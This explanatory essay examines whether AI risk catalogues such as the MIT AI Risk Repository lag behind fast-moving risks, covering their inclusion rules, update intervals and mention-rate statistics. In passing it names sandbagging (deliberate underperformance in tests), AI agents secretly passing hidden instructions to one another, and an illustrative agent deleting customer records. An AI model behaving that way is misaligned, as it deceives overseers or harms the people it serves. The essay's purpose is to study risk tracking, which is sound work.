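# Do AI Risk Catalogues Miss Fast-Moving Risks, and How Should They Decide What to Track?

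## What AI risk catalogues contain and who relies on them

An AI risk catalogue is a maintained list or classification of the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm. Universities, standards bodies, legislatures and AI companies publish them. An engineer may go through one before releasing a product, an auditor may build a test plan from one, and a legislature may write one into law. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions have collected 74 such documents, all but five of which date from after 2020. AI has changed a great deal in that time, which raises the questions of whether the catalogues under-represent risks that change faster than anyone revises the lists, and what criteria their maintainers should use to decide which new risks to add.

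### Risk, hazard, harm and incident

Engineers use words such as "risk", "hazard" and "event" more narrowly than most people do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out two competing definitions of risk from international standards. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The safety definition is more useful here. A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a stock of pathogens. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and its consequences are the outcomes that matter to somebody.

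Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) the passwords to its servers. The agent's access is a hazard. If the agent deletes the customer records, the deletion is an event, and the loss to the customers is the harm. The risk combines how likely the loss is with how bad it would be. An event that has happened, or nearly happened, becomes an incident once somebody reports it.

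Incident reports are a separate and incomplete record of AI risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the research group behind the collection of 74 documents, also runs a tracker that rates reported incidents on 13 types of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The group's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it does not capture harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A serious risk may therefore produce no incident that anyone could report.

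Catalogues use these terms loosely. The MIT collection lists both a hazard ("lack of transparency") and a harm ("environmental harm") as "risks," and it defines AI risk broadly as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. Few entries like these would count as complete statements of risk under Guide 51, because they include no estimate of probability or severity.

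### Four kinds of catalogue

Compilers of research databases gather and sort what others have written about AI risks so that readers can compare the dangers different authors identified. The main example is the MIT AI Risk Repository, described below.

Standards and practitioner lists are for people who build or buy AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in 2024. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it stresses human behaviour as a source of risk, including misuse and unsafe repurposing. OWASP, a software security organisation, keeps a list of ten risks with their remedies. IBM's AI Risk Atlas instead groups risks by whether they come from the training data, the running of the model, its output, its use as an agent, or something non-technical.

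Unlike the other lists, legal lists can ban uses of AI or attach duties to them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists prohibited practices in Article 5 and high-risk uses in Annex III. An entry in Annex III generally brings duties, including a risk management system and technical documentation. The entries are uses of AI rather than harms. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, note that delegated acts, a form of secondary EU legislation, can amend the list of high-risk uses. A separate 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models instead lists sources of risk: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and settings allow.

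In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper says that certain laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) use the size of the harm in defining a critical incident or risk, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Unlike a list of named uses, such a threshold doesn't need to be amended when a new cause of mass harm appears, at least as far as the size of the harm is concerned.

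The last kind is the list of dangers in AI developers' own safety frameworks, where companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI state which model capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that these short lists concentrate on capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or the automation of AI research, and on a few tendencies, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests). Their coverage of the setting in which people use a model is less systematic. Casper describes a still narrower focus, saying that developers and the government institutes in the United States and Britain worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risk.

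### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The Repository is the easiest catalogue to examine because its compilers publish the sources behind each entry. It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Risk Repository*). Each entry links the risk to two taxonomies and to the paper it came from, with a quotation and page number.

The figure of 1,725 counts categories and sub-categories as the source documents present them, not distinct risks, so "privacy risks" and the leaking of sensitive information can each be an entry. The same danger recurs many times because each document words it in its own way. Documents can also use one word for different things. Slattery and colleagues point out that one author may use "privacy" for a model that leaks its training data and another for freedom from government surveillance.

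The causal taxonomy records how a risk comes about. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system causes it, *intent* is whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and *timing* is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each also has an "other" value for mixed or unclear cases. Fraud using a cloned voice would be coded as human, intentional and post-deployment, and a chatbot's invention of a drug dose as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Of the coded entries, 42% have an AI system as the cause and 38% have a human. Risks that arise after deployment make up 62% of entries, and those that arise before it make up 13%.

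The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It has 7 domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
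| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
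| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

A single risk can span several domains. Coders placed 87% of the entries in this scheme; the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. Categories are safer to cite by name than by number because the numbering varies. The journal paper lists cyberattacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses them.

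This is Version 4, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced that December. The first version, in August 2024, drew about 770 entries from 43 documents. Version 4 seems to be the latest. In August 2026, the initiative's online resource index listed no update after the December one, and Golpayegani and colleagues still cited Version 4's totals that October.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, policymakers use the Repository to map risks, companies use it for internal assessments, and auditors base audits on its taxonomies. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, used it as a starting point for its own set of more than 80 risk scenarios, linked to over 100 controls. This evidence is self-reported, and much of it consists of testimonials that the Initiative selected. It shows that organisations consult and build on the Repository, but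 not how often an entry, or a missing one, changed a decision.

### Emerging risks and fast-moving risks

An emerging risk is new or newly important, and nobody yet knows its likelihood or severity well. A fast-moving risk changes materially in form, likelihood or severity between two editions of a catalogue. Many risks are both, but a risk with a long-established name can still move fast.

Biological weapons show how a category in a risk catalogue can keep the same name while something the risk depends on changes a lot. People feared these weapons long before language models existed, and the Repository has a subdomain that covers them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has scored how feasible it is for AI systems to generate laboratory protocols involving dangerous pathogens. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the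 scores for bacteriology and virology passed a threshold of five during 2025, and bacteriology was close to nine on a ten-point scale by 2026. These scores are only partial evidence about the risk, because they measure what a model can produce and not the chance of an attack.

Slattery and colleagues class AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, as an emerging area and ask for attention to it until researchers can confidently rule out sentience. The likelihood of such mistreatment is deeply uncertain, but that alone does not make it a fast-moving risk.

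Whether a risk counts as fast-moving also depends on how often the catalogue is revised. The EU took from April 2021 to July 2024 to get from the first proposal of the AI Act to its final text. A danger that changes character in eighteen months is fast compared with that process, but slow for a list revised monthly. Even a yearly cycle can be too long. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by about 100 experts, first appeared in January 2025, and its team issued an interim update that October, arguing that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report's chair says that the help language models can give hackers with cyberattacks, for example, has grown much faster than the means of detecting and blocking it.

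### The costs of a missing entry and of a long list

Omissions matter because people use catalogues as checklists. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers go through the 24 subdomains in design reviews, and that organisations demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A team might assign a test and a safeguard to each item, record both in a risk register (the organisation's log of identified risks), and give the register to an auditor, who checks each entry. Even if everyone follows this process correctly, a risk missing from the catalogue gets no test or safeguard, and the register still looks complete.

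When the project began, Peter Slattery worried that decision-makers would consult incomplete overviews and "develop collective blind spots", according to remarks published by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The worry is reasonable because the average framework in the Repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Pooling many frameworks helps, but it also makes any remaining gap more consequential. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, describes the Repository in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* as a "comprehensive checklist" for finding shortcomings in how organisations respond to AI. Researchers who rely on the checklist alone will not notice if every organisation has neglected a risk that is missing from it.

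How much harm an omission does depends on how else people look for risks. Risk management standards also recommend open-ended methods, such as expert interviews and structured "what if" sessions, and a team that runs these properly has a second chance to find what the list lacks. Ziosi and colleagues relay a view from earlier work that taxonomies reduce blind spots but may convey a "misleading sense of completeness" where empirical data are missing. Omissions matter more in law, because a use of AI that falls outside both Annex III and the product-safety laws the AI Act refers to is not subject to the duties for high-risk systems, however dangerous it proves. Companies may also shape a product to fall just outside a definition.

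Listing every risk makes a catalogue slow to use. A reviewer who gave each of the Repository's 1,725 entries ten minutes would need about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, before testing anything. The Repository records neither likelihood nor severity, an acknowledged limitation, so reviewers can't use it to decide which entries to examine first. Working from the 24 subdomains instead takes an afternoon, but malware and pathogens fall in the same subdomain. A bare list of mitigations also gives little guidance, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page sorts its more than 2,200 mitigations by who should act, when and against which risk.

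The usual solution is to rank the risks. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the MIT group and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess all 24 categories because managing AI risks requires knowing which are most urgent. The experts judged that, if nothing more is done, 18 of the 24 have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which the study defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. That threshold does not shorten the list much. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, five categories remained above it, few enough for a regulator or a company to act on.

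An extra entry is also much less of a burden in some catalogues than in others. A research database can take one more row because its users can filter the entries. A developer that adds a danger to its safety framework may have to devise tests for it, run them on each new model, and perhaps delay a release because of the results. Recording an emerging risk in a database now is consistent with keeping it out of a developer's framework until there is better evidence.

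## How a new risk enters a catalogue and where delay arises

Adding a row to the MIT Repository takes little work, but a newly discovered risk can't be added directly. It first has to appear in a published document that classifies AI risks. The Repository's team then has to find the document, accept it, copy out its risks and release a new version. Each step takes time, and some can keep a risk out altogether.

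### From the first search to the first edition

Slattery and colleagues ran their only database search on 4 April 2024. They searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The team tested the terms to catch relevant papers without returning too many irrelevant ones. The search would miss a paper that reports a new "attack" or "failure mode" without using "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

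The databases supplied about 13,000 records, and suggestions from experts and papers found by following citations brought the total to 17,288. To save time, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from their decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They labelled 264 random records to train it, then read titles and abstracts until they met a set of stopping conditions, including reaching 50 irrelevant records in a row and having seen all four key papers chosen beforehand.

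One of the four had not, because the program had placed it several thousand records further down. The team attributed this to a bug, switched to a different learning model, and found the paper within the first two records. The stopping conditions are meant to catch about 95% of relevant documents, so one misplaced paper doesn't show that they failed. But the program ranks records by their similarity to those the reviewers have already accepted, so a document that describes an unfamiliar risk in unfamiliar vocabulary is probably more likely than most to go unread.

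The team read 91 documents in full and included 43, about one in every 400 records. Of the 43, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts, so the keyword search alone would have missed just over half of the documents in the first edition.

Five people then copied each document's risks into a spreadsheet, and three people coded them. The first edition came out in August 2024, four months after the search. According to ITPro, the team warned at the launch that the database might lack emerging risks, risks specific to one field, and risks the researchers had missed because of their biases. The rules for choosing documents make the first two gaps likely.

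### The inclusion rules

Slattery and colleagues give a reason for each of their main exclusions. The drawbacks in the last column are inferences about how each rule affects a risk that is still new.

| Documents left out | The team's reason | Cost for a new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Those on a single category of risk | They wanted broad classifications | Researchers usually describe a new risk first in a paper about that risk alone |
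| Those on one sector, one place or one very specific AI tool | They wanted broad classifications | A danger first noticed in hospitals, say, has to wait for a general document |
| Commentaries, editorials, theses, book chapters and protocols | Pilot searches suggested many more records to screen but few more relevant ones | Early warnings often take the form of commentary |
| Those that only discuss existing frameworks | They wanted each risk in its original wording | Small, since the original document may still qualify |
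| Those on abstract sources of risk or on methods of risk assessment | They wanted specific risks to classify | A newly understood cause may have no entry of its own |
| Those not in English | They lacked the resources to retrieve and translate them | A framework without an English version stays out |

The rule against documents on a single category probably causes the most delay. Suppose a security researcher discovers that AI agents can pass hidden instructions to one another. The rule excludes her paper because it covers only that danger. Other researchers repeat the experiment, and their papers don't qualify either. The danger becomes eligible only once someone writing a broad survey of AI risks gives it a heading.

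The team added this rule after registering its protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. Researchers have written a great many papers on bias or privacy alone, and including them all would have overwhelmed a database meant for comparing whole classifications. The rule also gives some protection against fads, because a risk enters the database only if at least one author looking at the whole field considers it worth including.

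The team has applied the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. The 74 documents include one on harm to animals, one on robots and other embodied AI, and one on risks from interactions between AI agents. Each divides its subject into several risks, which may be why the reviewers accepted it. All three were added through expert consultation. A specialised paper can evidently be included if it has its own taxonomy and somebody suggests it, but much still depends on the reviewer's judgement.

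The language rule excludes less than one might expect from countries whose institutions publish in English. Eleven of the 74 documents have a corresponding author in China, and one is the AI Safety Governance Framework from a Chinese national standards committee. The rule is more likely to miss documents from places where regulators and universities write only for a domestic audience.

### Growth by recommendation

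Since the first edition, the Repository has grown only through recommendations. The team asks framework authors and other experts for documents it has missed, and anyone can propose one through a public form. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) explains that at least one reviewer checks each proposal against the original criteria. Since Version 2, one author has both extracted and coded the risks, taking unclear cases to the rest of the team.

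This keeps the work small enough for a research group to continue, but it also means nobody routinely repeats the coding as a check. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code each document would reduce bias and error. They also acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

Between May 2024 and March 2025 the team received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. Between March and December 2025 it received 78 and accepted 9, so the acceptance rate fell from 50% to about 12%. The totals don't show why the rate fell, but people may have proposed more papers on single risks or more documents that repeat existing frameworks, or the Repository may already have included the best-known frameworks. The team publicly records inclusions and exclusions in the Repository's spreadsheet, so anyone could sort the 69 documents rejected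 in the second period by reason and find out how many described a risk that the Repository lacked.

Recommended documents aren't necessarily recent. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, from 2018, entered the catalogue in December 2024. A discussion paper that the British government wrote for its 2023 AI safety summit entered in December 2025, about two years later. Recommendations have filled gaps in the original search as well as bringing in new material, so the number of documents in an update is a poor measure of how much recent thinking it contains.

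The larger weakness is that the team hears only about documents that people send it. A risk well known among bank fraud investigators, for example, will enter the Repository late if none of them has heard of it.

### Fitting new risks into older categories

A risk can be in the database for some time without a category of its own. Slattery and colleagues built their categories by *best-fit framework synthesis*, a method that health researchers developed to organise ideas from many studies. Researchers first code their data using the published taxonomy that best suits their purpose. They then look for common themes in whatever doesn't fit, and alter or add categories to make room for it. They code the data again and repeat the process until every relevant item has a place.

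Starting from an existing taxonomy produces a coherent scheme faster than inventing categories from hundreds of entries. The team recognises that the starting taxonomy also influences how coders see the risks. A coder may put a new risk in an old category because it more or less fits. The team tried to limit this by coding the exact words of each source rather than what its author might have meant.

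For the domain taxonomy, they started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It was among the most cited and most comprehensive documents in the collection, and Weidinger's group had revised it over several publications. It grouped 20 risks into six areas and labelled ten of the risks "observed" and ten "anticipated". The Repository's categories don't carry these labels, so a reader can't tell from them whether a risk has already caused harm.

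The revision took three rounds:

- One author coded 100 entries. The most common misfits concerned failures of AI systems and attacks on them, so the team created a seventh domain. It also added subcategories for competitive races and governance failure.
- After another 100 entries, the team rewrote labels that applied only to language models, and made room for AI welfare although it was a minor theme in the data.
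- After the remaining 577 entries, the team divided one subcategory in two, separating AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems that merely have dangerous capabilities.

These rounds show that the method can repair a large omission. The seventh domain, which the starting taxonomy lacked, held 26% of all entries by spring 2025, more than any other domain. Rare risks can also get a category. AI welfare has one, although it accounted for less than 1% of entries.

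Best-fit synthesis changes a catalogue's categories only when an entry doesn't fit them, as may happen with a new kind of risk. If a familiar risk becomes ten times more likely, its description stays the same, so the coder puts it in the same category as before. The method is therefore of little use for detecting fast-moving risks that already have a name, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Since the first edition, the team has added 31 documents and nearly 950 entries, but only one subdomain, multi-agent risks, in spring 2025. The first 777 entries may have already covered nearly every kind of AI risk, or the 23 categories may be broad enough to fit almost anything. A test with outside coders would help to decide between these explanations, particularly if the coders recorded how confident they were that each entry fit its category.

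The causal taxonomy is based on an even older source, a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how AI might become dangerous. The paper divided risks into those before and after deployment, and that division has remained through every revision. Slattery and colleagues note that developers now release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again, which makes the division less clear.

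The team also puts each entry in only the most relevant subdomain, even if it fits several. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use. With this rule, each risk counts once when the team calculates each subdomain's share of the database, and updates are easier to keep consistent with earlier coding. But Slattery and colleagues expect new categories of risk to emerge where their domains intersect, for instance when developers combine language models with robots. An entry about such a robot would go under either system safety or human-computer interaction, and someone filtering the database by the other domain would not see it.

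### How long the wait is

The delay between the first public description of a risk and its appearance as a named entry, the cataloguing lag, can be written as a sum of four parts:

$$L = a + b + w + p$$

Here $a$ is the time from the first public description to the first research paper, and $b$ is the time from that paper to a general framework that includes the risk. $w$ is the wait until the team closes its list of documents for the next edition, and $p$ is the processing time from then until the release. The team controls $w$ and $p$ directly. It influences $b$ through its rules, since accepting papers on single risks would make $b$ close to zero.

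Processing seems to take only about a month, since the team counted recommendations up to March 2025 for the version it released that April. The first edition took four months from search to release, but it involved far more documents.

The wait $w$ can be worked out from the release dates that the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives:

| Version | Released | Documents | Entries | Months since the previous version |
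|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 4 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 4 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 8 |

Take a framework that comes out at a random moment in the 16 months between the first version and the fourth. It has a 4 in 16 chance of falling in each of the shorter gaps and an 8 in 16 chance of falling in the longer one. Within a gap it waits, on average, half the length of the gap. (This assumes that processing takes about the same time for every edition, so that the closing dates are spaced like the releases.) The average wait is

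$$w = \frac{4^2 + 4^2 + 8^2}{2 \times 16} = \frac{96}{32} = 3 \text{ months}$$

The gaps are squared because more frameworks arrive during a longer gap and each waits longer on average. At the end of 2024 the team planned to issue an update every quarter of 2025, which would have made the average wait six weeks, but it issued two that year. The March 2026 journal paper describes a twice-yearly review cycle, and regular six-month gaps would again make the average wait three months.

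The position has since got worse. If Version 4 is still the latest in early October 2026, the current gap is ten months long. Even if a new version came out now, the average over the whole period would rise to

$$w = \frac{4^2 + 4^2 + 8^2 + 10^2}{2 \times 26} = \frac{196}{52} \approx 3.8 \text{ months}$$

This average is a minimum because the next edition has not been released yet. If it came out in December 2026, the average would rise to 4.3 months, and a framework that just missed the last edition would have waited a year. The lack of a release doesn't mean the team has abandoned the project. Slattery and colleagues say that maintenance depends on continued institutional support, and they have promised to state on the website if the Repository becomes a static archive.

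Whether a wait of three or four months matters depends on how fast the risk is changing. If the AI capability behind a risk doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ over $t$ months. With a doubling time of a year, the capability would grow by about a quarter during a wait of 3.8 months, which would be tolerable. With a doubling time of four months, it would nearly double in the same wait and grow almost sixfold over a ten-month gap. The risk may not grow sixfold too, since safeguards may also improve and attackers may face other bottlenecks. But a severity assessment made at the start of the gap would be unreliable by the end.

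The wait for the next edition may still be the smaller part of the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a risk takes three months to reach a research paper ($a$) and another twelve to reach a general framework ($b$), then waits three months for the next edition and takes one month to process. The total is 19 months. Publishing twice as often would save six weeks, while admitting the original paper could save up to a year. Real values for $a$ and $b$ have to come from the dated histories of particular risks, and they probably vary a lot. But unless $b$ is usually very short, changing which documents are eligible would reduce the delay more than publishing more often.

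The model also leaves out rejection. It applies only if somebody recommends the first general framework that mentions a risk and the reviewer accepts it. If either step fails, the risk has to wait for another framework. At the acceptance rate of late 2025, a typical recommendation had about a one in nine chance of being accepted. A good general framework that includes a new risk presumably has a better chance, so the risk would probably need fewer than nine attempts. Even so, the four-part sum is best read as the lag when the first framework is recommended and accepted.

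### When medical researchers update their reviews

Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer. A systematic review gathers every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, that meets preset criteria. It can go out of date when new trials appear.

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for later evidence that would have changed the reviews' conclusions. Such evidence included the discovery of a serious harm, or a treatment effect that gained or lost statistical significance or changed in size by at least half. The median review lasted 5.5 years before such evidence appeared. For 23% of reviews, however, it appeared within two years, and for 7% it already existed at publication. Reviews of cardiovascular medicine went out of date faster than others.

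A five-year revision cycle would have suited the typical review but left almost a quarter of the reviews misleading for three years or more. A catalogue of AI risks that revises all its categories on one schedule has the same problem if some of its risks change much faster than others. The 5.5-year figure itself does not carry over to AI, because it describes reviews of treatment effects, not lists of risks.

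Later work in medicine moved away from fixed timetables. In *When and How to Update Systematic Reviews* (2016), Paul Garner and colleagues recommend asking whether the question still matters, whether relevant new studies or methods exist, and whether including them would change the findings or their credibility. If the answer to any of these is no, the update can wait.

Researchers now run *living systematic reviews* on questions where evidence arrives quickly, updating them continually as new studies appear. *Living Systematic Review* (2017), by Julian Elliott and colleagues, gives three conditions that make this worth the effort: the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change what people believe. Reviewers repeat their search at short intervals, often monthly, and say in advance how they will decide whether a new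 study calls for a revised analysis. They can return to ordinary updating once the evidence has settled.

The Repository's team also describes its database as living, and it keeps adding documents. But it has not repeated the database search of April 2024, and its review cycle follows the calendar, with no published trigger for an early update. Repeating the search would find frameworks that nobody thought to recommend. It would take less work than the original search because the team would only need to screen records added since then, and the screening program can already learn from thousands of past decisions.

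A trigger is harder to borrow because a list of risks has no treatment effect that could lose statistical significance. The nearest equivalent may be the share of new entries that fit existing subdomains badly or not at all. Coders already notice such entries, so counting them would add little work, and the team could revise its taxonomy early whenever the share passed a preset threshold. This trigger would respond to new kinds of risk, but evidence that a familiar risk is getting worse would have to come from incident reports or tests of AI models, which are outside the frameworks.

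## What mention rates can and cannot show

The Repository's coding can also be used to count how many frameworks mention each kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues report that 3% mention AI welfare and 7% mention multi-agent risks, and they conclude that frameworks have not yet integrated these emerging areas. If they are right, the figures are direct evidence that catalogues under-represent new risks. But a mention rate can be low for several reasons, and some of them don't involve anyone overlooking the risk.

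### Counting documents and counting risks

A category's *mention rate* is the share of reviewed frameworks that contain at least one risk in that category. A framework counts once whether it spends a hundred pages on the risk or one line. The Repository also publishes each category's share of all extracted risks, which depends on how finely authors divide a subject.

The two measures can rank categories in opposite orders. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of documents and make up 3% of risks. Competitive dynamics, such as companies cutting back on safety to get ahead of rivals, appear in 21% of documents but make up only 1% of risks. In round numbers, five documents supply 50 entries on multi-agent risks, while 15 documents supply 20 on competitive dynamics. Someone who looked only at the share of risks would think multi-agent risks were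 better covered.

The table gives the latest figures from Slattery and colleagues in descending order of mention rate, next to the rates from their first edition.

| Subdomain | Share of documents, December 2025 | Share of documents, August 2024 | Share of risks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 54% | 5% |
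| Compromise of privacy | 56% | 61% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 59% | 8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 41% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 46% | 7% |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 34% | 4% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 37% | 4% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 32% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 39% | 3% |
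| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 34% | 5% |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 32% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 27% | 3% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 34% | 8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 24% | 4% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 32% | 2% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 32% | 4% |
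| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 20% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 12% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 20% | 1% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 12% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | no such category | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 2% | under 1% |

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, a 2024 paper by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues written to support standards for general-purpose AI, covers 20.

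The average framework covers about 8.4 of the 24 subdomains, so the average mention rate is about 35%. This means that a subdomain is, on average, missing from nearly two thirds of frameworks, and the 27% rate for governance failure is only a little below average. The rates for multi-agent risks and AI welfare are much lower and need a separate explanation.

### Five documents out of 72

Slattery and colleagues also publish a grid of which subdomains each document covers, so anyone can repeat the count. Two of the 74 documents contain no risks that the coders could place in a subdomain, which leaves 72. Five of these mention multi-agent risks, or 6.9%:

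- the paper by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024)
- *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Usman Anwar and colleagues (2024)
- *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Risto Uuk and colleagues (2025)
- *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025)
- a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI (2025)

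Only two documents (2.8%) mention AI welfare: a 2016 literature review by Taylor Meek and colleagues, and the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. The recount matches the published figures for both categories and is within about two percentage points for the other subdomains.

With counts this small, one document more or less changes the result noticeably. A *Wilson interval* gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. It is the range of underlying rates that would be reasonably compatible with the observed count if the documents were a random sample from a much larger body of frameworks. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ documents, the limits are

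$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for the usual 95% level. With 5 out of 72 the interval runs from 3% to 15%, and with 2 out of 72 from 1% to 10%. The simpler formula in most textbooks would put the lower limit for AI welfare at minus 1%, which is impossible, so it is a poor choice for rare categories.

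These intervals are only a rough guide because the 72 documents are not a random sample and some share authors. They also don't account for coding errors. Someone who only wants to know how many of the Repository's documents mention a risk doesn't need an interval, since the 72 documents are then the whole population.

The intervals show that the order at the bottom of the table is uncertain. Unequal performance across groups appears in 12 of the 72 documents, which gives an interval of 10% to 27%. That overlaps with the interval for multi-agent risks, even though one rate is more than double the other.

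### The breakdown by year

Splitting the documents by publication year changes the picture for multi-agent risks. The intervals are in brackets.

| Published | Codable documents | Mention multi-agent risks | Mention AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 41 | 0, or 0% (0–9%) | 1 |
| 2024 | 20 | 2, or 10% (3–30%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 11 | 3, or 27% (10–57%) | 1 |
| All years | 72 | 5, or 7% (3–15%) | 2 |

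If the five documents were scattered at random among the 72, the chance of all five falling among the 31 published since the start of 2024 would be about 1.2%. A few dates are uncertain, but the differences are too small to matter. Slattery and colleagues date two documents differently in another table, which would make the counts 0 of 40, 2 of 22 and 3 of 10. The MIT AI Risk Initiative dates one survey to 2024 that the grid puts in 2025. Mentions of AI welfare show no trend.

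Mentions of multi-agent risks seem to have risen rapidly, although the overall rate is only 7%. Frameworks from before 2024 don't include these risks, but more than a quarter of those from 2025 do. Framework authors may therefore be catching up, with older documents pulling down the average.

Broader frameworks could explain some of the rise from zero to 27%, but not all of it. Documents from before 2024 cover 7.3 subdomains on average, those from 2024 cover 10.4, and those from 2025 cover 8.9. The mention rate for cyberattacks and weapons also rose, from 46% before 2024 to 80% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

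A more serious problem is that the team created the multi-agent category only in spring 2025, after it had already added 56 documents to the Repository. All five mentions come from the 18 documents it added in that update and the next. Of the 41 documents published before 2024, 40 were in the Repository before the category existed. Unless somebody went back and checked those 40, they would have zero recorded mentions even if they discussed multi-agent risks.

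The team seems to have left the coding of the first edition's documents almost untouched. The 41 codable documents from that edition are still in the Repository, so their coding then and now can be compared. In 21 of the original 23 subdomains, the same number of these documents have a mention as in August 2024, and in the other two the number differs by one. This is a clue that nobody looked for multi-agent risks in the older documents, but it isn't proof, since a careful search might have found none.

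If nobody did look, the fair denominator is the 18 documents added since the category was created. Five of 18 is 28%, with an interval of 13% to 51%. By year, the counts are 0 of 1 for 2023, 2 of 6 for 2024 and 3 of 11 for 2025, with no sign of a rise from 2024 to 2025. The apparent trend could be due entirely to when the team added the category.

Rereading the 54 older documents would settle the matter, perhaps in a few weeks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, would be a good place to start. It covers 16 subdomains, more than any other document in the first edition, but the grid shows no mention of multi-agent risks, even though assistants that act for different people will presumably have to deal with one another. If a reader found a mention there, the 7% would be too low by an unknown amount. Until the documents are reread, we can say only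 that between 7% and 28% of the Repository's frameworks cover the subject, depending on how many older mentions the coding missed.

### One specialised paper

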